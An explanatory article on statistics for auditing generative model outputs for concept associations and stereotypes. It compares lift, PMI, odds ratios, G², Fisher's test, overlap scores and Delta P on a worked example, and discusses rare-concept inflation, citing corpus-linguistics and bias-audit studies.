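# Association statistics for auditing what generative models link together

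## What does it mean to say that a generative model links two concepts?

Generative models are AI systems that produce new text or images in response to a prompt. People who audit them often want to know which ideas appear together in the outputs, such as whether stories about immigrants tend to be about poverty, or whether pictures of people running mostly show men. A single output cannot answer such a question. Any pattern would show up as a difference between, for example, hundreds of stories about immigrants and hundreds of stories about other people.

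The arithmetic for finding such patterns predates generative models. It comes mostly from corpus linguistics, the study of language through large collections of text, where researchers have long searched for pairs such as "brush" and "teeth" that occur near each other unusually often. An auditor applies the same method to a model's sampled outputs. Two concepts are associated, in this sense, if they appear together in those outputs more or less often than they would if they were independent, meaning that the presence of one did not change the likelihood of the other.

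### From outputs to counts

An audit starts with a choice of prompts. *StereoTales* (Le Jeune, Duchesne and colleagues, 2026) crossed 79 attribute values ("senior", "immigrant", "high income") with 36 scenarios, such as playing chess or going to the hospital, to make 2,844 prompts. Each prompt imposes one attribute on the main character and leaves the others open. Running every prompt once through each of 23 language models, in each of ten languages, produced about 650,000 stories of roughly 200 words.

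An extractor then decides which concepts each output contains. It can be a person, a classifier, an object detector or a language model, and its mistakes carry over into the counts. *StereoTales* used three language models, each of which filled in a profile of each story's protagonist across 19 attributes. The majority answer was recorded for each attribute, or "unknown" if there was no majority.

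The process for images is much the same. In *Is What You Ask For What You Get?*, Abdel Magid, Pan and colleagues (2024) generated several pictures per prompt with text-to-image models and used an object detector to list what each picture contained, such as a woman, a wheelchair or a pair of shorts. They measured a concept's frequency as the share of images in which the detector found it, and a pair's frequency as the share in which it found both concepts.

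The unit of counting here is the output. Baroni and Evert (2010), in *Collocations & Contingency Tables (Pt. 1)*, distinguish three ways in which words can co-occur: within a few words of each other, within the same stretch of text, or in a grammatical relation such as adjective and noun. For the second kind, they ignore repeats, so a sentence from Dickens in which a hat rolls "over and over" counts once for the pair "hat" and "over". Auditors have good reason to follow this rule, because counting word tokens would give one story that uses the word "poor" fifteen times the same weight as fifteen stories that each use it once.

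The rule ignores how the two concepts relate. A story with an immigrant protagonist and a poor neighbour contains both "immigrant" and "poor", even though they describe different people. Le Jeune and colleagues avoid this problem because their extractors record only the main character's attributes, but an object detector that lists everything in a picture does not avoid it.

### Observed and expected counts

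A raw count of joint appearances means little, because common things often appear together by chance. Baroni and Evert give the example of "is to", which occurs 260 times in the Brown corpus, a collection of about a million words of American English. "Is" occurs there about 10,000 times and "to" about 26,000 times. If all the words were shuffled into random order, "is to" would still occur about 260 times, so the count is no sign of attraction between the two words. A much smaller count can be much stronger evidence of a link. In *Analyzing co-occurrence data*, Gries and Durrant discuss the verb "regard" in the pattern "regard X as Y". The verb appears in that pattern 80 times in a corpus of British English, while chance would predict about 0.5 occurrences.

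The comparison rests on a two-by-two table, which sorts all outputs into four cells: those with both concepts, those with only the first, those with only the second, and those with neither. The observed count, O, is the number of outputs with both. The expected count, E, is the number that would contain both if the concepts were independent:

E = (outputs with the first concept × outputs with the second concept) ÷ all outputs

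Suppose an auditor has sampled 10,000 stories, of which 1,000 have a protagonist from group A. The concept "poor" appears in 2,000 of the stories, including 300 of the 1,000 with a protagonist from group A.

| | "Poor" present | "Poor" absent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protagonist from group A | 300 | 700 | 1,000 |
| Any other protagonist | 1,700 | 7,300 | 9,000 |
| Total | 2,000 | 8,000 | 10,000 |

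The base rate of a concept is the share of all sampled outputs in which it appears. For "poor", it is 20%. If group membership made no difference, 20% of the 1,000 stories about A would feature poverty, so the expected count E is 200. The observed count is 300.

In the same example, "indebted" appears in 100 stories, 30 of them about A. "Smuggler" appears in one story, and its protagonist belongs to A.

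| Concept | Stories containing it | Base rate | Observed with A | Expected with A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor | 2,000 | 20% | 300 | 200 |
| Indebted | 100 | 1% | 30 | 10 |
| Smuggler | 1 | 0.01% | 1 | 0.1 |

E can be a tenth of a story because it is an average. If we put a single smuggler in one of the 10,000 stories at random, that story will be about A one time in ten.

Which concept has the strongest link to group A depends on how the link is measured. If we count stories beyond the expected number, "poor" comes first with 100, followed by "indebted" with 20 and "smuggler" with 0.9. The order reverses if we divide the observed count by the expected count, which gives ten for "smuggler", three for "indebted" and one and a half for "poor". An auditor who mainly wants to know whether any link exists may be reluctant to conclude much about "smuggler", since it appeared only once.

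### Who decides how common the group is

The 1,000 stories about group A may exist because the auditor wrote A into 1,000 of the prompts, or because the prompts left the protagonist open and the model produced a member of A one time in ten. The two-by-two table is identical in both cases, but the marginal total for A reflects the auditor's choice in the first and the model's behavior in the second.

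When the prompt specifies the group, as in *StereoTales*, the auditor sets the group's base rate, so it carries no information about the model. It still affects the comparison of O with E. Suppose the auditor had put A in half of the 10,000 prompts, and the model still wrote about poverty in 30% of the stories about A and about 19% of the others. The observed count would be 1,500 and the expected count about 1,220. The ratio of observed to expected would fall from 1.5 to 1.23, even though the two rates had not changed, because stories about A would now make up half of the pool that supplies the baseline.

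When the prompt names neither concept, the group's frequency is also a finding. For example, in pictures of people with a limb difference, Abdel Magid and colleagues' detector found sticks together with shorts, though the prompt mentioned neither. The sticks looked like branches and were perhaps meant as crutches. But these frequencies still depend on the choice of prompts. In the same study, about 60% of the pictures for prompts about jogging contained a woman, while about 80% of those for running contained a man. An auditor who adds more jogging prompts will therefore find more women, which will shift every count that involves women. Abdel Magid and colleagues advise choosing prompts that suit the purpose of the audit.

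Auditors often specify the group in the prompt because this takes far fewer stories. If a model includes members of group A in one story out of a hundred, an auditor who waits for them to appear needs about 100,000 stories to get 1,000 that include them. An auditor who specifies the group needs only 1,000 stories, but can't learn from them that the model rarely writes about A unless asked.

It also matters which of the two concepts the prompt fixes. When Le Jeune and colleagues made the protagonist a woman, a surplus of administrative jobs passed their statistical filter for only 3 of the 23 models. When they gave the protagonist an administrative support job and looked at gender, a surplus of women appeared in all ten prompt languages. The first figure is a count of models and the second a count of languages, so they can't be compared directly. Still, an audit that tried only one direction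 could easily have missed the link.

### Training data, representations and outputs

People use the phrase "the model's associations" for at least three things: words occurring together in the training text, concepts lying close together in the model's internal representations (the long lists of numbers the network computes between prompt and output), and concepts appearing together in the model's output. The two-by-two table of an output audit describes only the third, and there is good evidence that the others cannot substitute for it.

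*How Far Can Bias Go?* (Thaler, Köksal and colleagues, 2024) measured the same link in training data and in outputs, using OLMo, a language model whose training corpus, Dolma, is public. For 220 occupations, the researchers counted how often gendered words appeared in the same sentence as the occupation in Dolma, then checked the gendered words in more than 3 million responses from three versions of the model. Only 28 of the occupations leaned female in the corpus. The base model's outputs followed the corpus closely and slightly exaggerated its shortage of women. The versions with instruction tuning, which is further training on requests and suitable answers, gave less skewed outputs, but the stereotyped pattern across jobs persisted. Some of that drop in skew may come from the prompts, since the base model received unfinished statements and the tuned versions received questions. Even so,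 an auditor could not have learned what any of the three versions writes from a count in Dolma alone.

Other researchers have compared training data with model behaviour using pointwise mutual information (PMI), a score that is high when two words occur together more often than expected. Yahia, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing LLM Bias across Training*, used pairs of sentences that differ in a stereotyped term, such as one calling Italy's people lazy and one calling them diligent. From samples of the training corpora, they computed how much more strongly "Italy" is associated with "lazy" than with "diligent", counting words as co-occurring if they appeared within 40 words of each other. They then checked which sentence the model assigned a higher probability. Before training, the difference in association was unrelated to which sentence was more probable. From about step 2,000 onwards,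 the relation was consistently positive, and it largely persisted through the later stages of training.

Co-occurrence in the corpus therefore affects which of two ready-made sentences the model scores as more likely. But a model can assign the stereotyped sentence a higher probability and still almost never write either one. The contrast with OLMo's outputs, where instruction tuning did reduce the skew, is consistent with this difference between scoring and writing, although the two teams studied different generations of the model and used different tests.

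Qu and Xie (2025), in *Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models*, related PMI to a model's accuracy rather than to a count of its outputs. They computed PMI for pairs of words in the 400 million image captions of a public dataset, LAION-400M, and tested CLIP, a model that matches images with text, on synthetic pictures showing those pairs. CLIP recognised an object more reliably when it appeared next to something that often accompanies it in the captions. The correlation between PMI and accuracy was 0.97, and accuracy was 14 percentage points higher for the top 5% of PMI values than for the bottom 5%. For LLaVA, a chatbot that uses CLIP to process pictures, the correlation was 0.70 on one set of questions about images and 0.62 on another.

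These relationships are strong, but here PMI predicts whether the model gets the answer right. CLIP as tested produces no stories or pictures in which anyone could count concepts. LLaVA does produce answers, and Qu and Xie found that, on questions where "yes" was correct, it answered "yes" more often when the concepts in the question had a high PMI. That is a tendency in its outputs, but it differs from a tendency to put two concepts in the same output. The claim that PMI predicts model bias can therefore be true of the sentence preferences in Yahia and colleagues' work, yet be little help to an auditor who wants to know what stories a model would write.

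Internal representations and outputs can also show different associations. In *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, Fuentes and Mueller (2026) found a direction in the representations of three open models that tracks how expert the user appears to be. Adding a remark such as "I'm a woman" or a statement of the user's race to professional questions shifted the position along that direction, but hardly changed the reading level of the answers, which was their measure of behaviour. The direction did affect behaviour in a simulated hiring task, where pushing one model's representations along it raised the share of candidates hired from about 50% to 75%. Reading level is a narrow measure, and counting the concepts in the same answers might have revealed differences that it missed.

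Tests of bias have also shown this mismatch. *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (2026) describes earlier findings that a score computed from a model's internals can change while its behaviour on a task stays the same. A social association can be available to a model without determining its answer, especially when the prompt supplies better evidence. A link may therefore exist inside the network even when O equals E in the output table, because it may never affect the outputs that an auditor samples.

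### An association is not yet a stereotype

The counts do not show whether a link is offensive or banal. If group A in the invented audit consisted of unemployed people, it would be unsurprising to find 300 stories about poverty where independence predicts 200. Le Jeune and colleagues deliberately assessed harm separately from statistical association. Their statistical filter kept pairs that occurred at least twice as often as expected and passed a significance test. These included both "senior" with "retired" and "Jewish" with a financial profession. To judge harm, they asked 247 people in the United Kingdom to rate the 1,580 associations that the filter had found across all models and languages. About 15% had a median rating of at least 4 out of 5, which the team used as the threshold for a harmful stereotype.

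## What does each statistic measure?

The concept with the strongest link to group A already depends on whether an auditor uses lift or the plain surplus of stories, and there are many more scores to choose from. Gries (2022) notes in *What do (some of) our association measures measure (most)?* that two reviews covered more than 80 of the scores used in linguistics. Most of the common scores use the two-by-two table in one of four ways. They divide O by E, measure how easily chance could have produced the gap between O and E, measure how far two sets of outputs overlap, or subtract one rate from another.

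The formulas below use a letter for each cell of the table. In them, a is the number of outputs with both the group and the concept (the same as O), b is the number with only the group, c is the number with only the concept, and d is the number with neither. N is the total number of outputs. For "poor", a = 300, b = 700, c = 1,700, d = 7,300 and N = 10,000.

### Ratios

Lift is O divided by E. A lift of 1 means that the concept and the group are independent. The name comes from data mining, where analysts applied the statistic to products in shopping baskets.

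Pointwise mutual information is the logarithm of lift, usually to base 2:

PMI = log₂(O ÷ E)

Church and Hanks, in *Word Association Norms, Mutual Information, and Lexicography* (1990), took the PMI formula from a 1961 book by the information theorist Robert Fano and used it to find words that belong together. PMI is measured in bits, and each additional bit doubles the lift. In 44 million words of Associated Press news, "set" followed closely by "off" scored 6.2 bits, which is more than 64 times the rate expected by chance. Taking the logarithm doesn't change the ranking, but it puts surpluses and shortages on the same scale, so twice the expected count gives +1 and half gives −1. If no output contains both concepts, PMI is minus infinity.

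PMI is symmetric, so "poor" has the same score with group A as group A has with "poor". Church and Hanks used a version that was asymmetric because it tracked word order, and concepts in a story or picture have no such order. In their news text, "doctors" came shortly before "nurses" 99 times and shortly after it only 10 times.

After excluding pairs that occurred five times or fewer, Church and Hanks also offered a very rough rule that pairs with a PMI above 3 tend to be interesting. Linguists still use this threshold, but it makes little sense in an audit. If group A makes up a tenth of the stories, a concept's lift with A can't exceed ten, so its PMI can't exceed 3.32. A concept reaches that maximum when every story containing it is about A, as with "smuggler". If A made up an eighth of the stories, the maximum would be 3 and no concept could pass the threshold.

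Gries has a similar complaint about word pairs. In the British National Corpus (about 98 million words), "quick advance" has a PMI of 3.37 and "quick time" has a PMI of 2.21, so only "quick advance" passes the threshold. But because "time" is far more common than "advance", the highest PMI that "quick time" could reach is 9.3, compared with 14.7 for "quick advance".

Normalised PMI (nPMI) is an attempt to give every pair the same ceiling:

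nPMI = PMI ÷ −log₂(O ÷ N)

Normalized pointwise mutual information (NPMI) equals 1 when two concepts appear only together and 0 when they are independent, and it approaches −1 when they never appear together. "Smuggler" and A score only 0.25 because, although every smuggler story is about A, 999 stories about A have no smuggler.

The odds ratio compares odds instead of frequencies:

Odds ratio = (a × d) ÷ (b × c)

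Among stories about A, the odds of poverty are 300 to 700, or 0.43. Among the rest, they are 1,700 to 7,300, or 0.23. Dividing the first by the second gives an odds ratio of 1.84. Analysts usually report its logarithm, which is 0 when there is no association. Stories about A feature poverty 1.59 times as often as the others (30% against 18.9%), and readers can easily mistake the odds ratio for this ratio of rates.

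For audits that specify the group in the prompt, the odds ratio has an advantage over lift. The lift for "poor" falls if the auditor puts A in half of the prompts instead of a tenth, but the odds ratio is 1.84 in both cases. However, the odds ratio is unreliable when a cell is empty. No story outside group A contains a smuggler, so c is zero and the odds ratio for "smuggler" is infinite. Adding 0.5 to every cell, a common remedy, reduces it to 27.

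### Evidence

The same lift can come from one story or a thousand, but a lift based on one story is less reliable. Evidence scores measure how hard it would be to explain the table if the two concepts were independent.

Pearson's chi-square is the oldest of them. For each of the four cells, it squares the difference between the observed and expected counts and divides by the expected count, then adds the four results to get the score. Converting the score into a probability relies on the normal distribution, which is accurate for large counts but not for small ones. Lancaster University advises linguists not to rely on chi-square when any number in the table is below about 5.

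Dunning (1993), in *Accurate Methods for the Statistics of Surprise and Coincidence*, showed that the normal distribution can greatly exaggerate how surprising a rare word is. If a word is expected to occur 0.1 times in a 100-word passage, the true probability of seeing it at least once is 0.095. The normal distribution gives 0.0022, which is too low by a factor of about 40. Because most words in any vocabulary are rare, he proposed a different test, G².

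G² compares two explanations of the same table. In the first, all stories share one rate of poverty, 20%. In the second, stories about A have their own rate (30%) and the rest have theirs (18.9%). Dunning's method is to work out how probable the observed counts are under each explanation, divide the first probability by the second, and multiply the natural logarithm of the result by −2. This comes to the same thing as a sum over the four cells:

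G² = 2 × the sum of observed × ln(observed ÷ expected)

For "poor", the four terms are 121.6, −93.5, −97.2 and 100.7. They add up to 31.7, so G² is 63.4. If group and concept were independent, G² would exceed 3.84 in about 5% of samples, provided the counts were not too small.

Chi-square and G² are never negative, even when a concept appears less often than expected. A concept that is unusually rare in stories about A can therefore score as high as one that is unusually common, so an auditor who sorts concepts by G² can't assume that those at the top are linked to A. To separate the two cases, Gries multiplies G² by −1 when the observed count O is smaller than the expected count E.

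Fisher's exact test holds the totals of the table fixed and calculates, without approximation, the probability of a split at least as uneven as the observed one. For "smuggler", that probability is 0.1, because there is one smuggler story and a tenth of all stories are about A. G² gives about 0.03 for the same table, and chi-square gives 0.003. G² is much closer to the exact value, but an auditor using G² with the customary cut-off of 0.05 would still accept a link that rests on one story. Dunning suggested that Fisher's test might be better than his own. *Using Fisher’s Exact Test to Evaluate Association Measures for N-grams* (2021) describes Fisher's test as the one researchers consider most accurate for pairs of words.

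Linguists also use the t-score:

t = (O − E) ÷ √O

The t-score divides the surplus by √O, a rough estimate of how much a count of that size would vary by chance. The score is always less than √O, so a concept with one joint appearance scores below 1, however high its lift.

### Overlap

Dice and Jaccard come from ecology, where biologists wanted to know how similar two habitats were or how often two species lived in the same places. In an audit, they measure how far the set of stories about A coincides with the set of stories containing the concept:

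Dice = 2a ÷ (2a + b + c)

Jaccard = a ÷ (a + b + c)

Dice and Jaccard both run from 0, when the sets have nothing in common, to 1, when they are identical. They always rank concepts in the same order. LogDice, which dictionary makers favour, is 14 plus the base-2 logarithm of Dice, so its maximum is 14 and it falls by one point each time Dice halves.

None of these formulas contains d, the number of outputs with neither concept, so adding unrelated text to the collection doesn't change the scores. This is convenient for a dictionary maker but a serious flaw for an auditor, who needs d to calculate the count expected under independence. Overlap scores can show that two concepts often share an output, but not whether they do so more or less often than expected. Suppose half of all stories mention a family, including exactly half of those about A. "Family" then has no association with A and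 its lift is 1, but its Dice score would be 0.17, three times that of "indebted".

### Differences

Delta P is the rate of the concept in one group's outputs minus its rate in the rest:

Delta P = a ÷ (a + b) − c ÷ (c + d)

Gries (2013), in *50-something years of work on collocations*, borrowed Delta P from research on associative learning, by way of the linguist Nick Ellis. In that research, it measures how well a cue predicts an outcome. It is the probability of the outcome when the cue is present, minus the probability when the cue is absent. For "poor", Delta P is 0.30 minus 0.189, or 0.111. A thousand stories about A therefore include 111 more that feature poverty than a thousand stories about everyone else.

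Researchers on algorithmic fairness call the same subtraction the demographic parity difference. Demographic parity holds when each group receives an outcome, such as a loan offer, at the same rate, and the difference is the gap between those rates. With two groups, it is identical to Delta P. With more than two, some software instead reports the gap between the groups with the highest and lowest rates, which is usually larger than the gap between any one group and the rest.

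Delta P is directional, unlike the other scores so far. In Gries's example, the word after "in spite" is almost certain to be "of", but few occurrences of "of" follow "in spite". A symmetric score gives one number for both facts. Among 262 fixed two-word expressions from the spoken part of the British National Corpus, Gries found 68 whose Delta P values in the two directions differed by at least 0.5.

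Delta P can also be calculated from concept to group, as how much more likely a story is to be about A if it contains the concept than if it doesn't. In the invented audit, this reverses the ranking. The scores are 0.063 for "poor", 0.202 for "indebted" and 0.900 for "smuggler", which scores highest because the only story containing it is about A. The reversed score also depends on how many prompts the auditor devoted to A. Therefore, when the prompt fixes the group, Delta P describes the model only if it is calculated from group to concept.

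### The three concepts compared

| Score | Direction | Poor | Indebted | Smuggler | If every count doubles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lift | Symmetric | 1.5 | 3 | 10 | No change |
| PMI (bits) | Symmetric | 0.58 | 1.58 | 3.32 | No change |
| nPMI | Symmetric | 0.12 | 0.19 | 0.25 | No change |
| Odds ratio | Symmetric | 1.84 | 3.95 | Infinite | No change |
| G² | Symmetric | 63.4 | 31.2 | 4.6 | Doubles |
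| Chi-square | Symmetric | 69.4 | 44.9 | 9.0 | Doubles |
| t-score | Symmetric | 5.8 | 3.7 | 0.9 | Rises by 41% |
| Fisher's test (probability) | Symmetric | Under 0.000001 | Under 0.000001 | 0.1 | Falls |
| Dice | Symmetric | 0.20 | 0.055 | 0.002 | No change |
| Jaccard | Symmetric | 0.11 | 0.028 | 0.001 | No change |
| LogDice | Symmetric | 11.7 | 9.8 | 5.0 | No change |
| Delta P | Group to concept | 0.111 | 0.022 | 0.001 | No change |
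| Delta P, reversed | Concept to group | 0.063 | 0.202 | 0.900 | No change |

The ratios and the reversed Delta P rank "smuggler" first, and all the other scores rank "poor" first. Every score ranks "indebted" second, but it may well be the most useful finding of the three. Stories about A mention debt three times as often as expected, and 30 stories support the claim. An auditor who reads only the top of a list could miss "indebted".

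### Strength and evidence

The last column of the table distinguishes the strength of an association from the evidence for it. Lift, the odds ratio and Delta P measure strength, which statisticians call effect size. They stay the same if the auditor samples 20,000 stories instead of 10,000 and every count doubles. The model's behavior is unchanged, but the larger sample provides more evidence, so G² for "poor" rises to 126.8, and the Fisher probability for "smuggler", now two stories out of two, drops from 0.1 to 0.01.

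G² depends on sample size as well as the strength of the association, so evidence scores are hard to compare across audits. "Indebted" has a G² of 62.4 in the larger sample, almost the same as "poor" in the smaller one, but its lift is 3 and that of "poor" is 1.5. G² also depends on how the stories are divided between groups. If the auditor keeps to 10,000 stories but puts A in half of them, G² for "poor" rises from 63.4 to about 168, because the comparison is more sensitive when the two groups are the same size. A table of G² scores for several models would be misleading unless each model had received the same prompts the same number of times.

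Effect sizes have the opposite weakness, in that they don't reflect how much data supports an association. In *What Are We Measuring in NLG?*, Yang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026) counted which tasks, metrics and quality criteria appear together in research papers on text generation. Papers on question answering were 9.4 times as likely as other papers to use a metric called exact match. Papers using a metric called coverage were 9.2 times as likely as others to assess a certain kind of factual accuracy. The ratios are similar, but 136 papers contained the first pair and only three contained the second. G² was 292.4 for the first pair and 8.0 for the second. After correction for the large number of pairs tested, only the first was statistically significant.

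### Do the standard scores measure association?

Gries's 2022 paper is the most direct criticism of treating G² and the t-score as measures of association. He argues that a score should depend on the thing it is named after and on little else. He compares G² to a cholesterol test whose results depend mostly on blood sugar, which is worth knowing about but is not a cholesterol level.

One of his examples compares campaign speeches by Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump. The word "hillaryclinton", from her web address, occurs 26 times in her speeches and never in his. The word "about" occurs 579 times in hers and 1,386 times in his, though his speeches contain nearly four times as many words. The two words have almost the same G² (81.6 and 81.7), but their odds ratios are about 200 (with the usual 0.5 added to each cell) and 1.6. By G², the words are equally characteristic of Clinton, though few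 people looking at the counts would agree.

He then tested how general the problem is, using the nouns that follow "fast", "quick", "rapid" and "swift" in the British National Corpus. In curves fitted separately for each adjective, the number of times a pair occurred explained 93% to 98% of the variation in G², while the log odds ratio explained 3% to 6%. When he pooled the adjectives, the t-score followed frequency even more closely than G² did. PMI was nearly unrelated to frequency and almost interchangeable with the log odds ratio.

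These percentages probably overstate the problem for an audit of a model's outputs. In a large corpus, most word pairs that occur at all occur far more often than chance predicts. "Rapid growth" appears 243 times, where the expected count is about 0.35. Subtracting 0.35 from 243 makes almost no difference, so the t-score is practically the square root of the count and depends almost entirely on frequency. In the invented audit, E is a tenth of the concept's total count, so frequency alone can't produce a high score. The "family" stories would have a t-score and a G² of zero, even though there are 5,000 of them.

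It can still magnify a weak link, which is why "poor" has twice the G² of "indebted" but half the lift. PMI and the log odds ratio are nearly equal when both words are rare, but that doesn't carry over here either, because a group that makes up a tenth or a half of the sample isn't rare.

Gries's solution is to report two numbers, the log odds ratio for association and the count for frequency. With natural logarithms, "poor" would have a log odds ratio of 0.61 and a count of 300 stories, and "indebted" would have 1.37 and 30 stories. "Smuggler" would have the highest log odds ratio, 3.30 after adding 0.5 to each cell, but a reader could see from the count that it is based on only one story.

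He also cites a 2008 study by Ellis and colleagues of how people process common phrases. Language instructors' views on which phrases were worth teaching depended more on PMI than on frequency, while learners' reaction times depended more on frequency. A score that blended PMI and frequency could not have shown this difference, so reporting them separately has some practical value.

### The case for mixing strength and frequency

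In 2003, Gries and Anatol Stefanowitsch ranked verbs by their attraction to particular grammatical patterns, using the probability from Fisher's test as the measure of strength. Gries now criticises this kind of score, but he once defended it. In *Collostructional analysis and other ways of measuring lexicogrammatical attraction*, Schmid and Küchenhoff (2013) quote Gries and Stefanowitsch's reasoning that a link is more noteworthy if more occurrences support it, and that the Fisher probability accounts for both the size of the effect and the number of observations.

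Schmid and Küchenhoff object that such a probability measures the evidence against independence, not the strength of the link. The probability can also be too small for software to represent. For the verb "give" in the pattern "give someone something", the computer returned zero. Pairs that all score zero cannot be ranked against each other, and very common pairs are the first to reach this limit.

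Still, an auditor with thousands of concepts and time to read fifty of them needs a single list, and there is nothing wrong with wanting that list to favour links that are both strong and well supported. Some scores mix the two openly. Sketch Engine, a tool for searching large text collections, offers one called MI3, which cubes the joint count before taking the logarithm:

MI3 = log₂(O³ × N ÷ (outputs with the first concept × outputs with the second concept))

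This is PMI plus twice the logarithm of O. "Poor" scores 17.0, "indebted" 11.4 and "smuggler" 3.3, the reverse of the PMI ranking. The related score MI2, which squares the joint count, has a better justification. If two concepts only ever appear together, their PMI falls as they become more common, and squaring the count prevents this. Gries accepts this point but thinks it doesn't justify mixing frequency back into a score that was nearly free of it. He objects less to logDice, which tracked association more closely than frequency in his data, whereas plain Dice tracked frequency more closely. But taking the logarithm doesn't change the ranking, so an auditor who reads only the top entries gains nothing by switching from Dice to logDice.

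All these mixtures share a weakness, which is that the formula fixes how much frequency counts and nobody has chosen that amount for reasons related to the audit. Squaring the count, for example, would give a different balance from cubing it. If the concern is how many readers will meet a link, Delta P already measures that in a unit people can understand, extra stories per thousand. If the concern is whether a link is real, the auditor can filter with an evidence score and then rank the remaining links by effect size, as Yang and colleagues do with G² and a ratio of rates. *StereoTales* filters in a similar way, but its minimum lift of 2 would have excluded "poor", which has a lift of 1.5 and appears in 300 stories, so the threshold needs as much thought as the score.

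### More than one "likelihood ratio"

"Likelihood ratio" also means different things in different papers, which matters when comparing audits. Yang and colleagues use it for the rate of a term in one set of papers divided by its rate in the rest, and they warn that this is the relative risk used in epidemiology and is unrelated to Dunning's test. The likelihood ratio of a diagnostic test in medicine has the same form, dividing the rate of positive results among the sick by the rate among the healthy. Dunning's ratio compares two explanations of the whole table, and people normally report it as G², also called the log-likelihood ratio, the log-likelihood score or LL.

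For "poor" and group A, the ratio of rates is 1.59, Dunning's likelihood ratio before the logarithm is taken is about 2 × 10⁻¹⁴, and G² is 63.4. All three could appear under the same heading in a results table, but only the ratio of rates describes how much more often the model writes about poverty when the protagonist belongs to A.

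## Why do rare concepts rise to the top?

Lists ranked by lift or PMI tend to begin with concepts that appear in only a few outputs, as "smuggler" did in the invented audit. Text analysts have long complained about this tendency, rare-concept inflation. *Handling the Impact of Low Frequency Events on Co-occurrence Based Measures* (Role and Nadif, 2011) repeats an example from a textbook on search engines. In a collection of news articles, the words with the highest PMI for "tropical" included "trmm", "itto", "ortuno" and "kuroshio", although the collection also contained "forest", "rain" and "island".

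The survey *Datasets for Fairness in Language Models* (2025) uses PMI to rank pairs of group words and trait words in BOLD, a set of 23,679 sentence openings from Wikipedia that bias researchers give to language models to complete. The top pairs include "him" with "warrior" and "elderly" with "psychiatrist", and eight of the top ten occur four times or fewer. The survey acknowledges that PMI inflates the scores of rare pairs but still treats these pairs as stereotypes that other tests often miss. That seems generous, because 58 group words and 178 trait words make 10,324 possible pairs, and chance alone could have put several of them at the top.

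Rare concepts rise to the top because small counts are noisy, auditors select the highest scores from a long list, and lift has a lower maximum for common concepts.

### Noise

A singleton, which is a concept that appears in only one output, has a lift of 10 if that output is in group A and 0 if it isn't. Its lift therefore can't be near 1, even if the model has no tendency to link it to A. A concept that appears in two outputs can have a lift of 0, 5 or 10. As a concept appears in more outputs, the possible values get closer together and extreme values become less likely.

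| Stories containing the concept | Chance of a lift of 3 or more if there is no link |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 10 |
| 5 | 1 in 12 |
| 10 | 1 in 14 |
| 20 | 1 in 90 |
| 50 | 1 in 14,000 |
| 100 | 1 in 50 million |

"Indebted" appears in 100 stories and has a lift of 3, which chance is very unlikely to produce. The same lift would be much weaker evidence of an association if the concept appeared in only ten stories.

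PMI can't reflect this difference because it ignores the amount of evidence, a problem that *Improving Pointwise Mutual Information (PMI) by Incorporating Significant Co-occurrence* (2013) points out. *Contrastive Analysis of Linguistic Representations in Large Language Model Outputs* (2026) raises the same problem for text that language models generate, and proposes merging rare expressions that share a meaning before computing PMI.

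Fan (2026), in *A Statistical Inference Framework for PMI Estimation and SGNS Word Embeddings*, derives a formula for how much an estimated PMI varies from one sample to the next. With n₁ for the number of outputs containing the group, n₂ for the number containing the concept, and PMI in natural logarithms, it is:

Variance of PMI ≈ 1/O − 1/n₁ − 1/n₂ + 2O/(n₁ × n₂) − 1/N

When O is much smaller than both n₁ and n₂, the variance is roughly 1/O, so the noise depends almost entirely on how many times the two concepts appear together. The formula gives a 95% range for the lift of about 1.4 to 1.6 for "poor" and 2.2 to 4.0 for "indebted".

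For "smuggler", however, the same formula gives a range of 9.4 to 10.6, which makes the lift look more precise with one story than it did for "indebted" with 30. The formula estimates the spread from the sample, and the sample contains no smuggler story outside A, so there is no spread to find. Fan derived the result for large samples, not for a single story. An auditor who adds error bars to PMI scores this way could make the singletons look like the most reliable findings.

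### Selection

Sorting the list and reading only the top distorts the results in favour of rare concepts. Noise alone doesn't favour them, because a singleton with no link to A has a one in ten chance of a lift of 10 and a nine in ten chance of a lift of 0, for an average of exactly 1.

Suppose the 10,000 stories contain 5,000 singletons, none of which has any real association with A. About 500 of them will appear in stories about A by chance. All 500 will have a lift of 10 and tie for first place, while the other 4,500 go to the bottom, where few people look. An auditor who reads the top fifty may see only coincidences, and the order of the tied words might be alphabetical. "Indebted", which is supported by 30 stories, would come after all 500.

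An extractor that lists every word or object it finds can realistically produce thousands of singletons. In *On Log-Likelihood-Ratios and the Significance of Rare Events*, Moore (2004) counted 52,921 distinct English words in 500,000 sentences from the Canadian parliament. About 33% occurred only once, and about 60% occurred five times or fewer. The problem is smaller in an audit like *StereoTales*, where the extractors choose from a fixed list of 79 attribute values.

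Moore also showed how to check whether singletons as a class contain any information. The parliamentary sentences came with French translations, and the aim was to find words that translate each other. If an English word and a French word each occur once, the probability that they land in the same pair of sentences by chance is 1 in 500,000. This is weaker evidence of a link than it seems, because the 17,379 English singletons and 22,512 French ones make about 391 million possible pairs, so chance would produce about 782 matches. Moore found 19,312. Chance could explain only about 4% of these, and the rest were probably real links.

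The same check provides much weaker support for singletons in an audit. Chance predicts 500 of them in stories about A. If the auditor finds about 500, there is no reason to believe that any of them reflects a real link. If the auditor finds 800, some are probably real links, but as many as 500 could still be accidents, and the counts can't show which. The check is weaker here because a smuggler has one chance in ten of appearing in a story about group A by accident, while Moore's words had one chance in 500,000 of appearing together by accident.

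### The ceiling on lift

A common concept can't reach the top of the list even if the model links it to A as strongly as possible. The joint count O can't exceed the number of stories about A or the number of stories containing the concept. Dividing the smaller of these totals by E gives a limit:

Highest possible lift = 1 ÷ the larger of the two base rates

Group A has a base rate of 10%, so any concept with a base rate of 10% or less can reach a lift of 10. "Poor", at 20%, can reach only 5. A concept that appears in more than half of the outputs can never reach 2, however biased the model is. Suppose 6,000 of the stories mention money, including all 1,000 about A but only 56% of the others. The lift of "money" is then 1.67, barely more than that of "poor", even though its delta P is 0.44, four times that of "poor".

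The minimum lift of 2 that Le Jeune and colleagues required excludes some links no matter how strong they are. If a model made 55% of its protagonists men, the lift between "man" and any occupation could not exceed 1.82, even if every plumber in the stories were a man. The maximum lift also depends on the number of groups. *StereoTales* has six age categories with equal numbers of prompts, so each makes up a sixth of the comparison and lift cannot exceed 6. With only two equally common groups, the maximum would be 2, and a concept could meet the threshold only if it never appeared in one of them.

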